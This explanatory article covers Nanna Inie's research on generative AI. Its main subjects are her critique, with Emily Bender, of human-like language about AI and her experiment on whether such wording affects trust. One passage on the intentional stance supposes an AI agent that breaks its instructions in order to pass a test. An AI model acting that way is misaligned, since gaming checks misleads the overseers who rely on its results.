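# Nanna Inie on human-like language about AI and on how people red-team language models

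## Who Nanna Inie is and what she studies

Nanna Inie is an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. She works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Researchers in this field usually interview, survey or observe users. Her university profile lists her specialities as "cognitive augmentation technologies" (tools that extend what people can do with their minds), computing education, and the security and safety of AI.

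Since 2023, much of her research has dealt with generative AI, technologies that produce text or images from a written request. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind that produces text. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text, and ChatGPT is the most familiar product built on one. The input to an LLM, called a prompt, may be a question, an instruction or a whole document with a request attached. The program calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this step until the response is complete.

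Inie studies what people think AI systems are and what they think they are doing when they use them. People may type much the same prompt whether they believe they are operating a text generator, consulting an expert or talking to a friend. Their beliefs matter because someone who expects expertise may check the output less carefully than someone who expects a statistical guess. Inie has argued against describing AI in human-like terms, with the linguist Emily Bender in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), tested whether such wording affects trust, and interviewed people who try to make LLMs fail.

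Her earlier research was about designers and their ideas. In *How Interaction Designers use Tools to Capture, Manage, and Collaborate on Ideas*, Inie and Dalsgaard (2017) studied the tools that designers of digital products use while a project is still taking shape. She returned to the subject in 2025 with a comparison across several creative fields. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computers and language, also lists a 2021 paper she wrote with Leon Derczynski, later her co-author on the interviews, about the opportunities and barriers between that research and her own field.

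From April 2021 to October 2024, Inie led a project called Adaptive Tools for Technical Knowledge Acquisition (ATTiKA). The Danish Villum Foundation funded it with a grant of about 2.2 million kroner, and the University of Washington in Seattle was the partner institution. (Bender works there, as does Steven Tanimoto, a co-author of the 2023 study below.) The project was about how to develop digital tools that help people who learn in different ways acquire technical knowledge. According to the Villum Foundation's *ATTiKA* page, that knowledge consists of knowing how to complete a programming task and knowing how to approach an open-ended problem with no set procedure. The project started from the premise that machines and tools "should make humans smarter". Much of what Inie has since written about generative AI can be read as examining whether it meets that standard.

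### The survey of creative professionals

ATTiKA funding also supported her first study of generative AI. In *Designing Participatory AI*, Inie, Falk and Tanimoto (2023) asked people in creative jobs what they thought AI was, and whether they feared it or looked forward to it. The paper appeared at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, as an extended abstract, a short format suited to preliminary work.

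The researchers shared an online survey through their own professional networks and on social media for about two months in late 2022. Anyone who considered themselves a creative professional could answer. Twenty-three people did, ten of them in Denmark and the rest in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Turkey and Morocco. They included game designers, illustrators, interface designers, a librarian, a video game writer, several academics and a teacher who taught children programming. Most did software-related work.

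Inie and her colleagues asked six open questions that called for long answers. Respondents defined AI in their own words and said whether a computer could be creative. They then answered the creativity question again, this time given a standard definition of a creative idea as original, useful and surprising. The other three questions asked what excited them about AI, what worried them, and what role it would play in their profession. About half the respondents saw the question on worry before the one on excitement, and the rest saw them in reverse, so that neither mood would skew the answers as a whole. The researchers then tagged each response and grouped the tags into themes.

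Respondents defined AI with different levels of technical depth and attributed different amounts of agency, or capacity to act by itself, to the computer. The seven respondents with a fairly deep technical understanding attributed no agency to it. Six had a more superficial understanding and also attributed none. The remaining ten had a superficial understanding and attributed a high degree of agency to it.

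This result points most clearly towards Inie's later work, since it suggests that people who know how the systems function are less inclined to treat them as actors. It is also fragile, because the sample is tiny and the researchers sorted short answers based on their own reading of them. One answer they give as an example of high agency calls AI "a computer that over time improves itself" by collecting information and human input, which could equally be a layperson's rough description of machine learning.

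The respondents disagreed about whether computers could be creative. Those who said they could not mostly argued that a system trained on existing human work cannot produce anything original. An illustrator reluctantly disagreed ("I kind of resent it - but yeah"), arguing that people also build their ideas from what they have seen before. Others added conditions that are not in the standard definition, such as intention, feelings, self-awareness or initiative. A machine could meet the standard definition without meeting any of these conditions, so part of the disagreement was about what the word means, which better software would not settle.

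Few people feared for their jobs. Three said plainly that they worried about AI replacing their work, and three more were somewhat worried, or worried but optimistic. Nine were not worried at all, and six were not worried yet. Thirteen were excited with little or no reservation, and four had mixed feelings.

The worries that did come up went beyond employment:

- **Quality.** Two respondents from the games industry expected a flood of mediocre products that would bury good small games or give a whole genre a bad name. People who think AI output is poor might be expected to feel safe from it, but here the poor quality was itself the threat.
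- **The creative process.** The illustrator objected that image generators deliver a result at once and skip the exploration and "happy accidents" through which ideas develop. If that weakened the "creative muscle", creativity as a whole could stagnate.
- **Copyright.** Only one respondent directly raised the use of other people's work as training data without credit, although many established artists were already protesting about it in public. Inie and her colleagues suggest that the others either did not feel threatened or expected a technical fix.

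Respondents who were not worried reasoned that AI depends on human input, that its output was unconvincing or "samey", or that their own work was too complex to imitate. The last two reasons were based on the tools of 2022, which have improved enormously since, so the low level of worry is weak evidence of how the same people would answer today. The hopes were more practical. Respondents expected to hand over repetitive tasks, try out many more ideas in a short time, and improve the finished work. Two also imagined using AI to help evaluate ideas or make decisions.

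Inie and her colleagues use these answers to argue for participatory AI, in which the people a system will affect help develop it. The idea comes from participatory design, a movement that began in the 1970s to give workers a say over the computer systems entering their workplaces. They argue that it is only fair for creative professionals to influence technology that will change their work. They also see a practical benefit, because developers often build generative AI before they know what it is for, and professionals know which parts of their work a tool could usefully take over and which it would spoil.

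The proposal is that participation should help professionals *understand*, *cope* with, *adapt* to and *exploit* AI. Understanding comes first, and the researchers hold developers partly responsible for it, saying they should make their systems explainable to a broader public. Coping includes sharing worries and strategies, such as avoiding AI altogether. Adapting means helping to develop specific models, and exploiting means helping to invent new uses for AI and perhaps new occupations, much as the invention of the camera led to the occupation of photographer.

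The survey supports the first part better than the others, because it found that many respondents had only a vague idea of the technology. It cannot show whether participation produces better tools, since nobody designed anything during the study, or whether AI companies would accept such an arrangement. Inie and her colleagues present the practical benefit as a hypothesis. They also warn that a sample from software-related jobs may be unusually welcoming towards AI, and they did not examine whether people's understanding of AI was related to how worried they were. Inie has continued to work on participation, and in 2025 she and 46 co-authors released a preprint on a Scandinavian approach to participatory AI.

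### The cognitive cost of generative AI

The complaint about the "creative muscle" led Inie, Falk and Tanimoto to ask more broadly whether people lose the ability to do the thinking that a machine takes over, or are freed to work on harder problems. They compared this to the arrival of calculators in algebra. The question is now central to Inie's research, which, according to her profile, focuses on the "cognitive cost" of generative AI, meaning the harm and long-term risks of handing complex mental tasks to it in creative and knowledge-intensive work. In May 2026 she contributed to Danish press coverage of AI in school exams, including an item in which experts warned of lost learning in upper secondary schools.

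The recent publications on her profile deal with other matters, such as red teaming and the carbon footprint of generative AI in human-computer interaction research. Other groups have measured the cognitive drawbacks of using AI, mainly among knowledge workers and students. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Workers' thinking also shifted from producing material to checking information, fitting the output into the task and overseeing the work.

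That fits the illustrator's fear but doesn't confirm it, because the workers judged their own thinking and were surveyed only once. Confidence in the tool may make people careless, but easy tasks could also produce both the confidence and the lack of scrutiny. A blog post from Microsoft Research, where several of the survey's researchers work, warns that generative AI can narrow the range of knowledge workers' ideas and weaken their memory of what they read or write. It also acknowledges that results are mixed and that some studies find gains in creativity when people use the tools well.

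*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pooled results from 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper treats the effect of generative AI as an open question, but suggests it might differ because generative systems take over composing thoughts, which calculators left to people when they took over arithmetic. The illustrator made nearly the same point about pictures in 2022.

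Deciding between these possibilities will take longer studies than most researchers have run, so evidence is scarcest on the long-term risks that Inie has said interest her. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, lists a randomized experiment in which 117 university students wrote essays with ChatGPT or with other kinds of support. The researchers measured what the students had learned on a single task at the end of the session. To test for lasting loss, they would have had to examine people without the tool, both before they started using it and afterwards. One study in the review did this with doctors who perform colonoscopies, but their software helped them spot polyps and was not generative.

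### The 2025 workshop on misuse

In September 2025 Inie and three colleagues, Piotr Przybyła, Matthew Shardlow and Clara Colombatto, held a workshop in Varna, Bulgaria, on the "misunderstood, misguided and malicious" use of language models, and edited its proceedings. In the preface to the *Proceedings of the First Interdisciplinary Workshop* (2025), they trace misuse to misaligned values, lack of knowledge and, "more rarely", malice. Misunderstood use covers describing LLMs in human-like terms and misplacing trust in them. Misguided use means using an LLM where its value is doubtful, or deploying it without training or safeguards. Malicious use includes misinformation, plagiarism and attacks on the models themselves.

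It was a small event, with 13 submissions and 11 accepted papers. Six fell under misunderstood use, two under misguided use and three under malicious use. Several dealt with human-like language about AI, and one of these shows how hard such language is to identify. In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) collected 600 sentences about AI from research paper abstracts and labelled each one by whether it presented the system as human-like. They used the collection to test two programs meant to detect such wording automatically. Both programs hide the name of the AI system in a sentence and use a language model to predict what belongs in the gap. One of them scores the sentence as human-like if, for example, "he" or "she" is more likely than "it" to fill the gap.

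The method has a weakness: the more often people write that an AI "understands" or "decides", the more readily a language model will associate those verbs with machines. Human annotators struggled too. On one batch of sentences, Lonke and colleagues measured their agreement at only 0.39 using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement rose to 0.92 after they excluded every sentence that either annotator had marked as inconclusive, so the annotators mostly disagreed about which sentences were clear enough to classify.

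## Why Inie and Bender want different words for AI

Bender and Inie object to sentences in which a computer program "thinks", "helps" someone or "tells" them something. They argue that this wording credits the program with abilities it does not have, and that it partly shapes how readers understand the program. In their view, misunderstanding the program leads readers to overestimate it, trust it too much and lose sight of who is responsible for it, which harms some groups more than others. They say more accurate wording is available and could become normal if enough people used it.

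Human-like language about AI is common. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues examined a year of paper abstracts from ACL, a leading conference on computers and language, and news articles from the same period. They found human-like descriptions of AI in 74% of the abstracts and 88% of the articles. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were becoming more common in work on LLMs.

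### The terms

Anthropomorphism usually means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) use the term only for what happens in the mind of a reader or user, and call what a writer or designer does "anthropomorphization". Feeling sorry for a chatbot is an example of anthropomorphism, while a journalist who writes that the chatbot "felt sad" is anthropomorphizing it, even if no reader believes it. Whether the journalist's wording causes the reader's feeling is a separate question that an experiment can address.

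They also distinguish anthropomorphizing by description, as when a newspaper reports what a chatbot "admitted", from anthropomorphizing by design, as when a company has its chatbot write "I". Ball (2026) notes in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that developers make most models produce informal, first-person text and engineer synthetic voices to sound human. Inie and her co-authors chose to study description because journalists, politicians and copy-editors spread the metaphors that shape public perception.

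Inie and Bender replace "AI" with "probabilistic automation". They consider "artificial intelligence" poorly defined because it does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and they find that discussions become clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. They chose "probabilistic" because the invented products in their study did different jobs but all supposedly relied on statistical analysis of large datasets. The new term is narrower than "AI", which also covers programs that follow hand-written logical rules. It still covers both a chatbot and a film recommender, so a writer usually has to add what the system is for.

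### Sorting the wording

In 2024 Inie and her co-authors drew four categories from earlier literature:

- **Cognizer:** the system knows, believes or decides.
- **Agency:** it collects, monitors or chooses, with some suggestion of intention or independence.
- **Biological metaphor:** it has neurons, synapses or a neural net.
- **Communicator:** users ask it things and it tells them things.

They identified cognizer words using FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the kind of situation they describe and lists the roles in each situation. The verb "imagine", for example, belongs to a situation called Awareness, in which whoever does the imagining has the role of Cognizer. To test a sentence, they looked up the word and checked who or what filled that role. "The model imagines a face" is anthropomorphizing because the model is the Cognizer, while "engineers imagine a better model"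 is not, because the engineers are. They looked up communication words in the same way, using the role of Communicator.

The test shows what a word normally implies about its subject, but not whether that implication is false for a given system. The agency category is looser, because machines do many things without anyone mistaking them for people. For example, "collect" is on the list, but a rain gauge collects water. The categories also overlap, since "see" is both biological and cognitive, and "decide" suggests both thought and agency.

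Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) expanded the scheme to eight categories in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a paper in the journal *First Monday* on the language of scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, a post on a blog about oceanography and teaching, gives these examples and replacements:

| Category | Examples | Suggested change |
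|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | intelligent, learning, believing | "speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription" |
| Products of cognition | skills, capabilities, being biased | "model mistakes" becomes "model errors" |
| Emotion | struggling, caring | avoid altogether |
| Communication | answering, explaining, suggesting | "answer" becomes "output" |
| Agent | helping, facilitating | "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT" |
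| Human role analogy | tutor, assistant | describe a tool that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | seeing, consuming | "the model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights" |

Inie and Bender want writers to attribute agency to people, but their last replacement leaves out the people who use the data. "Engineers use data to set the model's weights" would serve that aim better.

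DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) approached the problem from a design perspective. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, they analysed cases of people interacting with language technologies and classified the expressions that can make the technology seem human. They point out that all language is fundamentally human, so no chatbot text can be wholly free of this effect. They also warn that attempts to define what sounds human can dehumanize some people. For example, if sounding human means expressing emotion, people who express little emotion seem less human.

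### A rewritten passage and some hard cases

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, prepared paired versions of published explainers for an experiment, and these illustrate what rewriting involves. One passage is about recommender systems, the software companies use to rank products or videos for each customer. In the human-like version, these are "smart engines which make predictions" and strongly influence what people buy and watch. "Smart" is a cognizer word, and "influence" presents the software as an agent. In the plain version, they are "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions and influence customers, so readers can tell that the companies are responsible for the result.

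Rewriting lost more meaning in a passage about LLMs. The human-like version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version changes to "the mechanisms behind them". Despite its faults, the human-like wording identifies the puzzle, which is why an input leads to one output and not another. The plain wording could also refer to the arithmetic inside the model, which engineers do understand.

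Some single terms, such as "neural network", are just as awkward. The term is a biological metaphor, but it does come from simplified mathematical models of neurons from the 1940s. It is also the name people would use to look up the technique, so dropping it makes the text harder to check. Explaining that the network consists of adjustable numbers and is not an artificial brain probably does more good than renaming it.

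The *First Monday* paper proposes changing "the model shows bias" to "the model reflects bias", because only something with cognition can be biased. This seems too strict. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it tends to miss in one direction, without implying that it can think. "Reflects" can also mislead, because it suggests that all the bias comes from the data, when developers' choices may add to it. A writer who knows the cause can state it, for example by saying that the developers trained the system on too few examples from one group and that its error rate for that group is higher.

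Bender and Inie also recommend writing what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because the latter suggests that it has skills. The two phrases do differ in meaning, though to Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, this "seems like a small difference". A program may be good at summarizing, in that its summaries are accurate in tests, but not good for summarizing patient records, because of privacy or because nobody has time to check the summaries. That difference is a reason to keep both phrases. Without "good at", writers lose a short way to report measured performance and must give the test result instead, which is at least more precise.

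### What the programs can do

The complaint that AI researchers claim too much through their choice of words is fifty years old. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A name doesn't change what code does, so a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has only assumed that it understands, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He advised researchers to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of wishful mnemonics among the fallacies in thinking about AI, as the online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

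Bender and Inie quote McDermott's passage to support their case, but they go further than he did. McDermott considered the researcher guilty "until proven innocent", which allows that a program could pass the test. Bender and Inie hold that "even the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, so no performance could count as proof.

Their confidence rests on Bender's argument in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024) that developers train LLMs only on the form of language, the sequences of words, which gives the models no access to meaning. On this view, a person connects the word "kettle" to kettles and to what a speaker wants, while the model has only the words that tend to appear near it. Bender's premise describes current systems less well than those of a few years ago, because developers now also train models on images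 and on feedback about whether a program ran or an answer was correct. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives models access to meaning.

Recent mathematical results are a harder problem for the argument. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades. Bender and Inie can consistently reply that a proof is evidence about the output, not about any thinking behind it. That reply defends their objection to "intelligent", "believes" and "understands". It is a much weaker defence of their objection to "capabilities", which in ordinary technical use means only what a system can do under stated conditions. It also doesn't defend their separate claim that human-like language sells systems "likely to under-deliver". That claim is a prediction about performance, and the proofs are evidence against it, at least in mathematics.

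Even so, an impressive result can be described inaccurately. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text that an LLM produces before its final answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, they argue that this wording has led even experts to overestimate systems and pursue questionable research. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it, but someone who takes the preceding text for a record of how the system reached the answer may rely on it when checking for errors, and that text could be a poor guide.

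### Useful fictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a reason to use mental words without first settling what is inside the machine. Someone who plays against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, also describe attributing mental states as useful for inference. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. If he is right, it makes little sense to say that a program predictable in this way does not *really* believe anything.

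The stance is especially useful for investigating AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions towards a goal. An investigator who finds that an agent broke its instructions may write that its "motive" was to pass a test. The word condenses thousands of logged steps and implies that the agent will behave differently if someone changes how the test is scored. A description limited to inputs and outputs would be much longer, and readers might miss the pattern.

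Bender and Inie do not discuss Dennett in their article. They grant that metaphors are "helpful shortcuts" but worry that metaphors also "create an impression of understanding". The investigator can address this worry by testing the prediction. If the agent's behaviour changes with the scoring, the word "motive" has helped predict it, and the report can describe the test so that readers need not take the word on trust. If nobody runs the test, the word is a wishful mnemonic. Dennett's argument therefore supports mental terms more strongly in careful explanations of behaviour than in advertisements, where nobody is predicting anything.

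### What readers take from the wording

Downes asks whether human-like language really fools anyone. People talk about pets, appliances and the weather in human terms all the time without committing to a theory of what these things are. Inie and her 2024 co-authors partly answer this by arguing that few people know how an AI system works, and that the rest must build a simplified picture from what they are told. A driver who complains that the car "doesn't want to start", by contrast, already knows what a car is. Bender and Inie also cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater machine competence than "decision support systems" or even "machine learning".

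The experiment by Hou and colleagues is the most direct challenge to this step. They had 815 people in the United States answer questions about AI, read several pages of articles and then answer again. Each of four groups read about either LLMs or recommender systems, in either human-like or plain wording. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. They compared how much opinions changed in each group using Bayes factors. These measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so they can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

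With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers. For LLMs alone, it favoured no difference on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on the teacher question and was inconclusive on the rest. Although the wording had little effect, opinions could change in one sitting. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and afterwards saw its effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing.

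Two things limit the result. The plain version of the LLM text still contained "AI" and "deep learning", both of which Inie and Bender count as anthropomorphizing, so the study compared more of such language with less, rather than with none. The whole session, including surveys, also averaged only 38 minutes, which is very little compared with years of reading headlines. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could accumulate, but nobody has established that they do, so this remains the least secure step in the argument.

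### The four risks

Inie and her co-authors named three risks in 2024 and added a fourth in 2026. The first is misplaced trust, as when someone relies on a system for a medical or financial decision it cannot support. The second is that people infer one ability from another, so a person impressed by a program's fluent writing may assume that it also gives sound ethical advice. The third is confusion about who is accountable for errors, and the fourth is unequal harm to different groups.

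Much of the evidence they cite concerns how AI products are designed. The 2024 paper describes an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers of a group of robots. Bender and Inie's article mentions delusions linked to chatbots, and an association between frequent romantic exchanges with them and depression. The robots were physically present and the chatbots produced the conversation themselves, so these cases support limits on how companies build such products. They are weak evidence about the effect of a newspaper writing "the model thinks". Inie's own 2024 experiment found that wording had no overall effect on trust.

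The argument about accountability is stronger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also reports a study by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing a system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found no such shift, so the psychological evidence is mixed. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on psychology. One of Bender and Inie's examples, "AI systems need more and more power every year", leaves out the companies that build and run the systems, so readers can't tell from it who is using the electricity.

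A similar problem affects "hallucination", the usual word for false output. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that the word covers very different failures, including missing source material, unclear prompts and tampering with the training data. Different people would have to fix each one.

To argue that the harm is unequal, Bender and Inie rely on a 2025 article that found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and more likely to see it as magical. This makes it plausible that exaggerated claims affect some people more than others. But as they present it, the finding is a correlation between knowledge of AI and willingness to use it. It doesn't show that human-like wording makes AI seem magical, or that plainer wording would remove that impression.

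### Whether new words could spread

Bender and Inie concede that rephrasing "might feel awkward at first", but they expect it to become ordinary with persistent use, since people learn language patterns from one another. On June 25, 2026, they published a practical guide in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter to which Bender contributes. According to a passage in onfocus' *Buttondown on How to talk about AI*, they regard "tutor" and "co-creator" as overclaims that describe what a developer might wish to build and devalue the work of people who hold those roles.

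Established terms like "introspection" and "agent" also have both a narrow technical definition and a broad human-like sense, an ambiguity that plain terms lack. A company can benefit from the broad sense in its publicity and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this strategic polysemy in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). This ambiguity is a good reason to want different words, but companies that benefit from it can be expected to resist them.

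Some of the replacements are better than others. "Errors" works as well as "mistakes", and "automatic transcription" is clearer than "speech recognition". But the guide's suggestion for "AI agent", "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", is awkward to say and builds a criticism into the name. Ibrahim and Cheng take a more moderate position on research writing. They accept that human-like terms are often useful but argue that such terms can also narrow what researchers think to study. Even critics of human-like language find it hard to avoid. Bender and Inie's own article describes chatbots as "playing on our very human tendency" to make sense of language, which by their scheme turns the software into an agent.

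## Do human-like descriptions make people trust AI more?

Bender and Inie's case depends partly on the claim that people trust a system more when writers describe it in human terms. Inie and colleagues, including Bender, tested this in 2024 and found that, overall, people chose products with human-like descriptions about as often as products with plainer ones, with exceptions for a few kinds of product. Experiments by other researchers suggest that trust depends more on what a system is for than on how someone describes it.

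### How the experiment worked

The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs: recommender systems, personal assistants, driverless vehicles, military drones, legal aids, online health checks, tutors and shopping services. For each product, they wrote a human-like version and a plain version of a pitch of fewer than 80 words. The human-like version contained four or five expressions from one of their four categories (cognizer, agency, biological metaphor or communicator). The plain version replaced those expressions and kept most of the rest of the text.

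IntelliTrade, an app that suggests investments, had these two wordings in the cognizer category:

| Human-like pitch | Plain pitch |
|---|---|
| "an intelligent stock broker" | "an automated stock broker" |
| "identifies promising stocks" | "makes calculations about promising stocks" |
| "remembers your investment preferences" | "encodes your investment preferences" |
| "understands current news stories" | "processes current news stories" |
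| "predict promising investment opportunities" | "classify promising investment opportunities" |

Every participant saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, got the human-like pitch and the other got the plain one, and the participant had to pick between them. To measure personal trust, the researchers asked which system the participant would be more likely to trust as a user. To measure general trust, they asked which would give its users more correct or more helpful output. They asked for a choice rather than a rating because earlier psychological work had found that people judge difficult qualities more easily when they can compare two options.

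The random draw was necessary because people like some products more than others. About four in five participants in Study 1 preferred Shoppr, which plans meals and orders groceries, to WardrobEase, which reorders socks and jeans. Each product got the human-like pitch about half the time, so these preferences should roughly cancel out. If wording makes no difference, about half of all choices should go to the product with the human-like pitch.

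The researchers recruited 954 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 333 participants in Study 1 answered both questions about each pair. In Study 2, 307 people answered only the question on personal trust and 314 only the one on general trust, so that neither answer could influence the other. The researchers also paired each category of wording with different products in Study 2.

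### The overall result

Across both studies, when asked about personal trust, participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51.0%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49.0%). For general trust, the counts were 2,529 (50.9%) and 2,439 (49.1%). Chance could easily produce differences this small.

A small study can also miss a real effect, so the margin of error matters. If every choice were independent, the margin would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the true share for personal trust would probably lie between 49.6% and 52.4%. But each person made up to eight choices, and someone who likes plain language may pick the plain pitch every time. If each person always chose the same kind of pitch, the sample would amount to only about 620 independent answers, and the margin would be about 4 points. The real margin lies between these two figures.

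A share of 51% means that a product gained about two percentage points when it, rather than its rival, had the human-like pitch. At 52.4% the gain would be about five points, and under the extreme assumption it could reach ten. The experiment therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Answers to both questions in both studies slightly favoured the human-like pitch, with shares between 50.8% and 51.3%, which is compatible with a very small effect or none.

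### The exceptions

Wording made more difference for recommender systems and personal assistants. On personal trust, people chose the product with the human-like pitch about 56% of the time in both categories. For example, they chose the restaurant app re-Commender over IntelliTrade 70% of the time when re-Commender had the human-like pitch and 58% of the time when IntelliTrade had it. On general trust, people clearly preferred the human-like pitch only for recommender systems, choosing it 54% of the time.

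In Study 1 these two pairs carried the cognizer wording, so it looked as if words like "understands" and "remembers" were responsible. Study 2 was a check on this, because the same products now had agency wording and the cognizer wording had moved to tutors and shopping services. The table gives the share of personal trust choices that went to the human-like pitch:

| Products | Study 1 | Study 2 |
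|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and personal assistants | 56.5% (cognizer) | 55.0% (agency) |
| Vehicles and drones | 47.3% (agency) | 49.2% (biological metaphor) |
| Legal aids and health checks | 47.6% (biological metaphor) | 51.1% (communicator) |
| Tutors and shopping services | 51.6% (communicator) | 49.8% (cognizer) |

When the researchers swapped the wording between products, people still preferred the same products, and the cognizer wording lost its advantage. Across both studies combined, the cognizer category still had a statistically significant lead, with 667 of 1,252 choices (53.3%), but nearly all of that lead came from Study 1. The swap doesn't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the product, because the researchers tried each category on only four of the eight pairs.

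They also report that, within the legal pair, people seemed to prefer the plain description of Judy, an aid for jurors, and the human-like description of JurisDecide, an aid for lawyers. This is probably because random assignment happened to show more people those two versions together. In total, 346 people saw a plain Judy next to a human-like JurisDecide, while only 274 saw the opposite combination. People chose Judy 50% of the time in the larger group and 47% of the time in the smaller one, a difference well within chance.

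The researchers' main test of whether the effect varied by product has the same weakness, because it treats the 16 products separately. Comparing whole pairs largely avoids the problem, and the eight pairs still differ more than chance would usually explain (p is about 0.007 if the choices are independent). Their conclusion that the product matters is therefore better supported than the legal example.

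Age was the only personal characteristic significantly linked to people's choices, and only for personal trust. The link came mainly from participants aged 61 to 65, who chose the human-like pitch 81 times out of 120. Each participant made eight choices, so this group had only 15 people, and a few with consistent preferences could have produced the result. In the combined data, people over 65 split almost evenly, 76 to 84, although Inie and colleagues mention that this group strongly preferred plain pitches.

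The researchers ran 30 tests on age, gender, education, socio-economic status and computer knowledge. Two were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. They decline to draw general conclusions about age. The experiment also cannot show whether human-like wording has more influence on people who know little about technology, because only about 13 of those who answered the personal trust question rated their computer knowledge as below average. Their choices split evenly, 52 to 52.

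### The reasons people gave

Participants could explain each choice in their own words. Many distrusted both products and picked the "lesser of two evils", usually the one that would do less damage if it failed. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Others reasoned that computers are better at some tasks than others, such as handling numbers rather than text.

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, analysed about 3,000 of these explanations, from more than 450 people in over 30 countries, and grouped them into four lines of reasoning. Under "human favoritism", people trust a system more if a person helps produce or check its output. Some respondents preferred the driverless bus to the driverless truck because they assumed the bus would have a driver, although no pitch mentioned one. Under the "black box" rationale, the person checking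 must also be an expert. One respondent trusted JurisDecide over Judy because a lawyer could question its output and a juror could not.

The other two are called "OPSEC", short for operations security, and "Wicked world, tame computers". Planners call a problem "wicked" when it is too complex to have a clear solution.

These reasons help explain why wording had so little effect overall. Most concern what the product does, who checks it and what happens if it goes wrong, which were much the same in both versions. But a few respondents trusted a product because it felt human. One liked the language app Lingua because it "seems more human", and another compared a product to "a personal friend helping you out". If the same wording put other people off, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average near 50%. Inie chose not to count how many people gave each reason, because the answers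 were optional and often brief, so it is unclear how common this response was.

Some readers also failed to recognize the plain pitches as descriptions of AI. In Study 1, the plain pitch for Cameron, an email assistant, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". Another expected JurisDecide to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks".

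Inie and colleagues call this a significant risk of plain wording. Their third example is a participant who chose the dementia test MindHealth and wrote "I prefer this to AI", but that person had seen the human-like pitch. Neither the human-like pitch nor the plain one used the term "AI", so the missing label may matter more than the missing human qualities. This is a problem for the proposal to drop "AI" altogether, because people who want to avoid the technology need to know when a product uses it. A writer can prevent the confusion by mentioning once that such a product is usually sold as AI.

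### What the experiment could miss

The plain pitches still contained some human-like language. The researchers removed only the category they were testing, to study one kind of wording at a time. In Study 1, the plain pitch for the truck still included the phrase "never gets tired or distracted". IntelliTrade was still called a "broker", a human role that would count as anthropomorphizing under Inie and Bender's later scheme, and the name "Judy" stayed. Four of the 16 product names contained "AI" in both versions. The experiment therefore compared pitches with more and less human-like wording, which would make any effect harder to detect.

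The replacements also changed more than human-likeness. "Machine conditioning", which replaced "machine learning", is an unfamiliar phrase, and apps do not normally "classify" investment opportunities. Awkward wording might have put some readers off the plain pitches, while technical wording might have impressed others or hidden that the product was AI. These effects could have pushed the result in either direction or cancelled each other out. One participant who chose the plain version of a drone praised its "more engaging and descriptive presentation".

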